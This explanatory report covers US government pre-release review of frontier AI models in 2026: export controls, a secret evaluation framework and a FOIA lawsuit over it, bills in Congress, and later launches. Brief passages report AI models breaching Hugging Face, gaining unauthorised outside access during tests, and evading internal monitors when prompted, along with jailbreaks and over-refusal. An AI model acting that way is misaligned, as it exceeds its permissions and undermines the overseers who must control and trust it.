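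GPT-5.6, like Fable 5, runs on the developer's servers, so Commerce would have faced the same doubts about whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Rozenshtein suggested that some of a model's answers might count as "technology" under export rules even if access to the model does not. The rules define the term to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. On this theory, a ban on all foreign access would make sense only if the developer's filters failed to stop those answers, so the quality of the safeguards would become a legal question. Commerce could have pointed to the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6. *Harvard Law Review* was sceptical of the theory because the Anthropic letter controlled whole models and did not mention particular answers. It also argued that answers a model has not yet written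 are only "potential access", not a release.

The same essay considers other legal routes and finds them no stronger. Commerce could put AI models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden rule containing the category that would have covered model weights. The president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of many American sanctions. The Treasury has used sanctions against Russia to restrict cloud services, so this law may reach online access more easily. However, it bars controls on "informational materials", which could include a model's output. An existing emergency order on information technology would not help much because the government designed it for imports.

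All these laws deal with foreign people, foreign countries or goods that cross a border. None clearly lets the government stop an American company from offering a model to American citizens in the United States. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* criticised the government for using narrow export powers to stop Anthropic from offering Fable 5 to Americans. Americans lost access to the model only because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else.

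That may change if developers learn to check nationality reliably. They could then obey an export ban and keep selling in the United States, and the government would lose much of its leverage over domestic releases. During the dispute, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, HSF Kramer reported. A ban would still be very costly. Ball noted that investment in AI data centres assumes that American companies can sell to almost the whole world.

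The First Amendment might also limit what the government can do. Ball urged lawyers to find cases that would show making and using frontier models to be protected expression. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. thezvi doubted that a court victory would achieve much. He expected that if judges stopped the government from controlling how people use models, it would restrict who could train or run them instead.

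### Why a company might not sue

OpenAI had little basis for a lawsuit. It had agreed to a request, and the June executive order creates no right that a company can enforce. A judge would first have had to decide that there was a government action to review, and the models were public within two weeks.

Anthropic had an order to challenge but chose to negotiate, and Commerce lifted the export controls after 18 days. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the "supply chain risk" label from February, and HSF Kramer did not expect that case to be resolved until late summer or autumn. The firm concluded that negotiation may bring faster and better results than a lawsuit. The comparison is imperfect because the government also had reason to settle the export dispute quickly. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

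According to Ball, companies recover a significant fraction of a frontier model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. A company that had to delay a release and won in court a year later would already have lost most of that money. Companies can therefore have little protection even when the government's legal position is weak.

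### The security case for review

Whether the government should review models before release is a separate question from whether it was licensing them. Ball, who condemned the process, called the security concerns behind it serious and legitimate. Conner wrote that the action against Mythos might have been justified and that another administration might have done the same.

The argument for review depends largely on timing. If attackers and defenders get a powerful model on the same day, attackers can exploit the flaws it finds while defenders are still writing and installing fixes. thezvi argued that defenders therefore need a better model than attackers have, at least for a while. He added that attackers used to be short of talent because most skilled people don't want to be criminals, and that AI largely removes that constraint. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that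 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had recently warned of an imminent cyber threat from advanced AI.

A limited preview gives defenders this head start only if it includes the right ones. OpenAI did not name its 20 or so partners, so the security benefit of the GPT-5.6 preview is hard to judge. OpenAI complained that the preview kept the model from defenders. That was a fair criticism of such a short list, but there is still a case for giving a larger group of defenders early access.

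Developers had asked for outside checks. Two days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted the tests to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. He also thought the government should be able to block a model that failed, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations because no single lab should make such decisions alone. Heath suspected that the big companies wanted to gain legitimacy from the state and keep out competitors. Even if that is true, a company that profits from releasing a model is poorly placed to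 be the only judge of its safety.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that the June executive order had created much of what a mandatory system would need, because it called for a government test of when a model becomes dangerous. However, the order ruled out using that test for licensing. Rasser (2026) complained in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government had no trusted process for evaluating models and no proportionate remedies, only emergency export controls and pressure applied in private.

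Ball preferred that the government license private auditors instead of models. The auditors would examine how a whole company manages risk, including the models it uses only internally. He thought private bodies could pay experts more than the government can, buy computing power faster and win more trust abroad. At first the auditors would mostly check whether a company followed its own safety plan, and Ball admitted that this was a legitimate criticism. He replied that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, and that the leading developers are best placed to start. Under this plan, companies would still set their own requirements for some time. thezvi called it a reasonable place to start but "the least you can do".

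### The objections to review

Delay is the most obvious drawback. Developers lose income, and Ball argued that they can only learn to adjust their safeguards by watching large numbers of people use a model. GPT-5.6 offers some support for his argument, since its small preview did not lead to fewer unnecessary blocks at launch. Still, thirteen days is a short delay if the review finds a serious fault. Uncertainty may do more damage. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer warned in Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* that companies would hold back new models if they could not tell when or why the government might act. A published standard and a fixed deadline would answer most of that objection, but the GPT-5.6 review had neither.

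The risk consultancy RANE warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. thezvi replied that China restricts its models more than the United States restricted its own when they were equally capable. In his view, an American company could freely release a model that was only as good as the Chinese ones. But customers care about reliability as well as capability. Kahn reported that even American companies were talking more about open models, which they can run on their own computers, and that the most capable of these were Chinese.

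Strict controls have driven customers away before. William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, cites night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption as examples in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. These controls restricted foreign buyers, so they are stronger evidence against the ban on Anthropic's models than against a short review before a worldwide launch. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) drew a similar distinction, arguing that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States could regulate it better at home without stifling competition, as China and European states do.

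Chinese progress limits what a review can achieve. Kahn expected that within months an open model would match Mythos's ability to carry out attacks, and anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model. Holding back an American model therefore delays this threat only for a limited time. That delay is useful if defenders spend it repairing their systems, but it is a poor reason to restrict a model indefinitely.

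Favouritism is harder to guard against. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* objected that the government had used export controls selectively against a company it disliked, and warned that any later administration could do the same to any developer. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) found that companies had to deal with personalities and politics as much as policy. The request to OpenAI weakens the idea that the whole policy was a grudge against Anthropic, though Anthropic received an order rather than a request. Conner imagined an administration giving early access to the Republican National Committee before an election and denying it to the Democrats. Nothing suggests that politics shaped OpenAI's list, but outsiders could not have detected such influence because the names and criteria were secret. The talks about a government stake in OpenAI raise a similar concern, since the stake would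 give the government a financial interest in one of the companies it was reviewing.

Publishing the criteria and the list of partners would help. An independent regulator would be the traditional remedy, but the Supreme Court made it much harder to create one in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in the week the controls on Fable 5 ended. The lawyer Ben Rossen, quoted by thezvi, concluded that the president could remove the leaders of any new AI commission at will. Ball thought private auditors would partly solve this problem, because politicians would decide how safe models must be and technical bodies would decide whether a model met that standard.

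Critics cited by Roytburg and Nolan also said that a company has no legal recourse against an informal decision. This objection supports a more formal process, because a company could appeal a written refusal made under a statute. Conner wanted Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Ball compared the mood in the AI industry to that of cryptocurrency companies in the early 2020s, when even committed libertarians came to prefer clear regulation to unpredictable enforcement. Chilson and Thierer feared a similar shift in AI, and suspected that Anthropic would present a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's as the reasonable alternative to arbitrary export controls. A formal system would be slower to change and might favour large companies, but the government would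 have to give a developer reasons for stopping a release.

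## The unpublished framework of August 2026

OpenAI had accepted the limited preview while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later releases. The June executive order set a deadline of 1 August for the framework. On 3 August a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline" but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration has not published it since.

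The order made the tests for covered models classified, but not the framework itself. The official acknowledged that some of the material was unclassified, but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

### Who has read the framework, and what it contains

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. On Tuesday 4 August, officials went through the resulting framework with company staff at the White House. Forlini's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those present. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so even the companies that attended have had to rely largely on memory.

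Almost everything known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended the meeting or heard about it. The only official evidence is the June executive order, which set out what the framework had to cover, and a list of withheld records that the government produced in a lawsuit on 30 October.

| | Official documents | Anonymous accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Seven pages titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | Officials presented it on 4 August and allowed no copies |
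| Models covered | Models above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | 30 days before release |
| Reviewers | The NSA director designates covered models, after consulting others | Officials from several agencies |
| Trusted partners | Developers and the government may choose them together | Unclear |

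Anonymous sources in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) discussed which models are covered, and said that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One person told Axios in September that the government was in effect telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model. This may still be compatible with the order if companies use the loose definition to decide when to ask whether a model is covered, and the classified test is used to decide the answer. But a company could not work out the answer for itself in advance.

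GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have met the reported definition, but the much weaker Luna might not have.

The framework does not cover open models. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials said at the meeting they might add them later. The exemption covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most, although a voluntary framework would have had little influence over their developers anyway. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

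Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. The government learns more about what the public will get by testing a nearly finished model, but a delay at that stage harms the developer most.

Like the order, the reports do not specify what happens if officials are still testing on the thirtieth day. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy argued that a developer should then be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. No known account of the framework includes such a rule, or any limit on how long a model can stay with trusted partners, the stage that delayed GPT-5.6's public release.

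The security terms are also ambiguous. Axios reported that models under review would be stored in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) took this to include the developer's own staff. That would be a big change, because AI companies often use their unreleased models internally. But the order required protections against insider risk while the government has access to a model, so the rule may be meant for government employees.

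It is unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners under the framework. In October Conner was still asking whether it stops developers from sharing models with them. The answer could affect what the public learns, since the fullest government assessment of GPT-5.6 came from the UK AISI.

Axios reported in September that the framework also has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their models cause before release. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July was one such incident.

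### Smaller companies and the case for secrecy

Only invited companies know the framework's terms. Semafor reported concern in the industry that other companies might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Nolan reported that smaller and open-source labs worried that customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". An open model can't earn that label if its developer has no way to submit it, and even companies that work with open models were unsure whether they could submit them.

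On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy nonprofit, and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that he might have to withhold some parts, but warned that sharing the text only with the largest companies could help those companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity.

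Being left out has some advantages for smaller companies. A developer outside the framework does not have to hand over a model for 30 days, and Nolan noted that the exemption for open models could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. These advantages support narrow coverage but do not justify secrecy, because a small company would benefit just as much from a published exemption and could also plan around it.

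The White House did not answer Semafor's question about why it was keeping the text private. Mitchell reported two defences of the secrecy: that it protected national security and that the document was still evolving. The second is weak, because agencies regularly publish rules and later amend them. National security is a good reason to hide the tests, since a developer who knew the exact questions could train a model to do well on them. It is a much weaker reason to hide deadlines, the names of the deciding offices or any appeals process. Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, made the same distinction to Mitchell. De Mooy pointed out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

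### The freedom-of-information case

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation had requested the framework by 5 August. On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed the request that led to a lawsuit.

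Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to the ONCD, the OSTP, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS. According to its *Complaint* (2026), it requested the framework's text and records of its participants, their terms of participation, the legal authority, and the criteria for giving or refusing access to models. It did not ask for the classified tests or thresholds. It also requested records on GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched on 14 July under another part of the June executive order.

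Protect Democracy asked for fast treatment, arguing that each new model would go through the secret process before the public could examine it. On 17 August the ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group treated this as a refusal of fast treatment and appealed the next day. BIS and the Treasury did not reply within the ten-day limit. The OSTP told the group to deliver its request another way, which it did on 25 August.

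On 1 September Protect Democracy sued the four bodies in the federal district court in Washington. It asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order, to avoid waiting for the case to run its normal course. It argued that Congress had not seen the programme and so could not oversee it, and that courts could not review decisions they could not identify.

Within two weeks the government released 132 pages from the OSTP, almost entirely blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them except that OSTP director Michael Kratsios and US chief technology officer Ethan Klein had taken part in the discussions.

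On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report with the court in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The narrower request was easier to answer, but it no longer listed the criteria for choosing partners separately. Unless the framework itself contains those criteria, Protect Democracy might not obtain them even if it wins everything it requested.

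### The letter of 30 October

The ONCD answered for all four defendants in a letter on 30 October. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The ONCD included a Vaughn index, named after the 1973 appeals court case *Vaughn v. Rosen*, which describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it, so that the requester can dispute the reason without having read the record.

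Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index:

| Records | Dates in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 27 emails and one Commerce letter about trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

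Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified for national security. The government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage", which is hard to reconcile with the White House official's comment in August about unclassified material. The government may have classified the framework after that comment, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. If only some passages are classified, the government would normally have to release the rest, but the ONCD said it could not reasonably separate anything for release.

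Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires or allows secrecy. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. That law fits material from a company better than a procedure the government wrote itself.

Exemption 5 covers legal advice, communications with the president and discussions before a decision. The exemption for discussions before a decision would be a weak ground for withholding the framework, since the White House had called it complete. Hammond had told Mitchell in August that final agency decisions of this kind were "textbook public records". The case for withholding it may be stronger if the document was part of advice to the president.

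The government identified the draft order as the record on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE because it includes a discussion of authorities between the ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. But the draft dates from three days after Trump postponed the first signing, a month before the limited preview and more than two months before the framework. If the search was thorough, the four agencies had no later document setting out the legal basis for what they were doing.

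### What the partner emails add to the GPT-5.6 case

For GPT-5.6, the most informative entries are the 28 messages to AI companies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, they name trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model", and the names come from confidential customer lists sent to the ONCD. The first message is dated 25 June, the day of Altman's memo to staff about approving customers.

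The index is the first known government record that supports OpenAI's account of that procedure, and it shows that at least some lists went to the ONCD. It also casts doubt on the White House official's July statement that the scope of each release rests "entirely with the companies".

The entries do not name the companies. Some entries must concern other developers or later models, because they continue until 17 September. The Commerce letter may well be the one Lutnick sent to Anthropic on 26 June with a list of partners for Mythos 5. The index lists no message approving GPT-5.6's public launch, but this does not settle the dispute over the reported approval, because Protect Democracy had not asked for such a message.

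Exemption 4, for confidential business information, is probably the government's best argument for withholding the partners' names, since companies often keep their customer lists secret. The exemption would not justify withholding the rules officials used to choose among those customers.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November, and no later ruling is known. A judge can read the records privately before deciding whether the government must release them.

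### The senators' letter

On 3 August, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to six senior officials. Their letter, published by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026), cites the directive to Anthropic and the restriction on GPT-5.6. The senators asked for unclassified answers to nine questions within 30 days of receipt, but no public reply is known.

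The senators supported action against dangerous models but thought an unpredictable process would drive customers to Chinese models. As one example, they said Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate the July breach because American models refused too many requests. That is better evidence of overcautious safeguards than of harm from government review, although the senators suspected companies were tightening safeguards because of the review.

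Several of their questions apply directly to GPT-5.6. They asked who decides on customer access, what evidence a company can submit in its defence and how it can appeal. They also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer, even informally, to change a model, and how they record the instruction. Altman had said that OpenAI made "many changes" during its talks with the government, and a full answer would show whether officials had required any of them. The letter could not have stopped the limited preview, but if the answers had been public by June, OpenAI would have known then whose agreement it needed.

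The senators concluded that reviewing frontier models properly "requires a statutory framework".

### The bills in Congress

Several proposals would have Congress back some form of oversight, but they differ widely in how they would have treated GPT-5.6. None is known to have passed either chamber by early December 2026.

The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July and its referral to two committees; no later action is known. According to a supporter quoted by Capitol Releases, developers would have to publish safety frameworks, file transparency reports before releasing a model and report serious incidents. Independent verifiers would check them. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a fine of $1 million per violation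 in the sponsors' earlier draft. IAPP noted that the draft gave no federal agency a veto over releases.

If the bill keeps that approach, its rules would have let OpenAI launch GPT-5.6 on 26 June after filing its report. OpenAI published a system card that day anyway, so the main differences would have been an outside audit and no government-approved customer list. But the Commerce Department might still have used its export powers, so the bill might not have removed the pressure on OpenAI to wait.

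The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would go much further. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers would have to submit their most powerful models for government testing before putting them on the market. The Energy Department would run the programme. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives the threshold as more than 10^26 computing operations in training and the penalty as at least $1 million a day. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

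This bill would have legally required OpenAI to submit Sol if the model's training passed the threshold, which is likely for a frontier model. One department would have been in charge, instead of several offices. Terra and Luna might have been exempt if OpenAI had trained them with less computing power. The minimum fine alone would not have been much of a deterrent. If OpenAI had launched on 26 June and completed the tests only on 9 July, 13 days of fines would have totalled at least $13 million.

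Other senators have been working on disclosure. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 10 September) reported that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating an AI safety bill. Two weeks later, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported a measure, possibly the same one, under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. A disclosure law would have made OpenAI publish more about GPT-5.6, but would not by itself have delayed the launch.

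On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles for a law that would give the federal government a role in AI testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Such a law could have made CAISI's tests of GPT-5.6 a formal step, but officials' ability to delay the launch would have depended on what power Congress attached to the results.

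The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed after the Hugging Face breach, deals with emergencies rather than routine review. It would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to act against AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Lieu's office. To hold back GPT-5.6 under this law, the department would have had to treat the model as capable of such harm and issue an order. Treating Luna as that dangerous would have been hard to justify, and doing so for Sol would have gone well beyond OpenAI's own rating.

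Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

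## How later US frontier models were released

No new federal law governed the release of frontier models in the second half of 2026, so any evidence that GPT-5.6 set a precedent has to come from how companies and officials handled the next models. The first real test was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reached its first customers on 3 September, eight weeks after the public release of GPT-5.6. Google's Gemini 4 followed at the end of that month.

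The comparison below covers only some OpenAI and Google models. It leaves out Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Patterns in the launches it covers may not hold for these models, especially Anthropic's, because Anthropic had much worse relations with the government.

### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

In late July, shortly before the deadline for the August framework, Altman was due back in Washington to brief officials on OpenAI's latest advanced model, presumably Astra. Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline* reported that he would meet Bessent and Lutnick, who had taken part in the talks over GPT-5.6.

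On 7 August, three days after officials went through the framework with companies, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company had concluded this the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety tests, slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. A White House official told Axios, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". By both accounts, OpenAI made this decision itself and then told the government, whereas in June the White House had asked it to hold a model back.

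OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful. Its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. The breach of Hugging Face in July had also shown that OpenAI's test environments could fail. Astra was not involved, but the company paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks afterwards. It restarted one large training run only on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after the company accidentally left them connected to the internet. These incidents could explain a cautious September launch even if the government had never intervened over GPT-5.6.

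On 1 September OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating, the first for any of its models. GPT-5.6 Sol had never produced a complete working attack on well-defended software. Astra built one against a widely used browser in 29 hours, with experts supervising but not helping. That copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to turn an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control.

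The security company Irregular, which had also tested Sol, got somewhat less alarming results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra was still clearly better at hacking than Sol. If hacking ability alone had determined how the government treated a model, officials should have wanted at least as strict a launch for Astra as for GPT-5.6.

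### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cybersecurity work. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promised access for paying ChatGPT users and developers "over the coming days". If OpenAI kept to that plan, the restricted stage was probably shorter than GPT-5.6's 13 days.

OpenAI restricted particular abilities more tightly than the model as a whole. The ordinary version of Astra can review code and repair flaws, but it usually refuses to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, it completed 2.4% of such tasks, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted defenders. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to open Daybreak Blue to more defenders later.

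The September arrangement partly answered OpenAI's complaint in June that the limited preview kept its best tools from defenders, because a company could now use Astra to repair its software without being on a short list of approved customers. However, OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work on vulnerabilities by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

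OpenAI runs Daybreak itself. Organisations apply on behalf of their teams, and individuals verify their identity. Neither the launch announcement nor *Path to Astra* mentions a government request to limit Astra's release, but neither rules out that officials saw the list of first users, as they had for GPT-5.6.

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the launch to Anthropic's earlier restricted release of Mythos and said early access gave businesses a chance to fix vulnerabilities. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April, more than two months before the limited preview of GPT-5.6, was based on the same reasoning.

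### The government's review of Astra

In an interview on 2 September for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed that the government had reviewed Astra before its release. He called the review a "productive process" and said it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." He was at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where Lutnick interviewed him in front of foreign ministers. Ten weeks earlier, Lutnick had phoned to warn him against going ahead with GPT-5.6 without approval.

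Altman did not tell Axios which agency tested Astra, which version it received or how long the tests took. He said that working closely with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere" would become more important. This suggests that CAISI, the former US AI Safety Institute, was involved, but doesn't confirm it.

A full 30-day review of Astra under the June executive order would have begun on 4 August, the day officials presented the August framework. OpenAI spent much of that month strengthening Astra's safeguards, so officials probably had less than 30 days with a near-final version.

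OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that officials had not identified anything the company needed to change, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Two months earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 during its talks with the administration, according to Smillie.

Better preparation may explain the difference. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that OpenAI's criteria would class as serious. OpenAI's own searches found some that got Astra to help with exploits, and the company added countermeasures.

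But officials could have found grounds to object. OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try. According to Brockman, the government did not require any change on that point either. It may have accepted OpenAI's plans, or the review may have dealt only with hacking, the one capability that determines whether the June executive order covers a model.

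The Next Web argued that Brockman's reassurance was weaker than it sounded: "No approval was withheld because none was on offer." This is a fair description of the law, but it applies equally to GPT-5.6, and in July The Next Web had described that model's public release as following the government's sign-off.

### OpenAI's smaller models and the delay of GPT-6.1

On 22 September OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models. It rated both High in cybersecurity and gave them the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. They are therefore the closest later match to the models the government had asked OpenAI to hold back in June.

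OpenAI's introduction to the two models, added to the Astra system card, mentions neither a limited preview nor a government review. If the models went straight to customers, a High rating alone did not lead to a restricted release in September. It had not done so for GPT-5.5 either, so the treatment of GPT-5.6 looks more like an exception than a new rule for models rated High.

A week later, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1, was likely to be late. It is unclear whether officials had any part in the delay, so it is not evidence for or against a precedent.

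### Gemini 4

Google also began by releasing its first Gemini 4 model, Argon, to a small group. On 30 September it announced that it was giving the model to cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, added that Google gave no timeline for a public release. In June, by contrast, OpenAI had told customers to expect GPT-5.6 within weeks.

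Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists a trusted-access scheme called Fairwind among the model's safeguards and has sections on independent external testing. Google DeepMind had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, so a government evaluation of Argon would have been routine. It is not established whether one took place or what caused the earlier delays.

A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, followed on 28 October. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) described it as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities. Google made it available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, according to Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026).

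By then 41 days had passed since the first partners got Argon, about three times the length of the GPT-5.6 preview. Carbon took 13 days to get from announcement to general availability, the same as GPT-5.6. The matching interval isn't evidence that anyone in government was reviewing Carbon or choosing its users, because companies often announce a product before selling it.

### The releases side by side

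In this table, "not established" leaves a question open. It does not mean that no review or vetting took place.

| Model | Government access before release | Agency that tested it | First release | Who set the limit | Officials vetted users | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (26 June) | Yes, after about a month of briefings | CAISI, according to a source | About 20 organisations for 13 days | The government, by request | Yes, according to OpenAI | Reported by Axios, disputed by the White House |
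| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | Yes, length undisclosed | Not established | Daybreak organisations, with paying users due within days | OpenAI | Not established | OpenAI said officials required no changes |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 September) | Not established | Not established | No limit mentioned in OpenAI's introduction | Not applicable if there was no limit | Not established | Not established |
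| Gemini 4 Argon (30 September) | Not established | Not established | A small group of cybersecurity partners | Apparently Google | Not established | Not established |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (28 October) | Not established | Not established | General availability on 10 November | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's launch, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Whether the government had any part in those updates is not established.

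### Limits that companies chose and limits that officials requested

GPT-5.6 is the only launch in the table that a company has publicly said it restricted at the government's request. OpenAI said it delayed Astra and limited the model's cyber abilities because of its own safety rules. This explanation is credible because OpenAI first published those rules in 2023, long before the White House took an interest in individual launches, and because Astra was the first model to trigger the strictest of them.

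*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a Futurum Group analysis for business customers, goes further and argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google "independently concluded" that they should withhold their most capable hacking configurations from general sale and give them only to trusted users. Each company does have such a programme, but "independently" is doubtful. All three had commented on the same draft of the August framework and were dealing with the same officials. Axios also reported that every frontier AI company had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a joint letter on the pace of development. A company that expects a request to restrict its model may prefer to choose the restrictions itself, which would look like an independent decision from outside.

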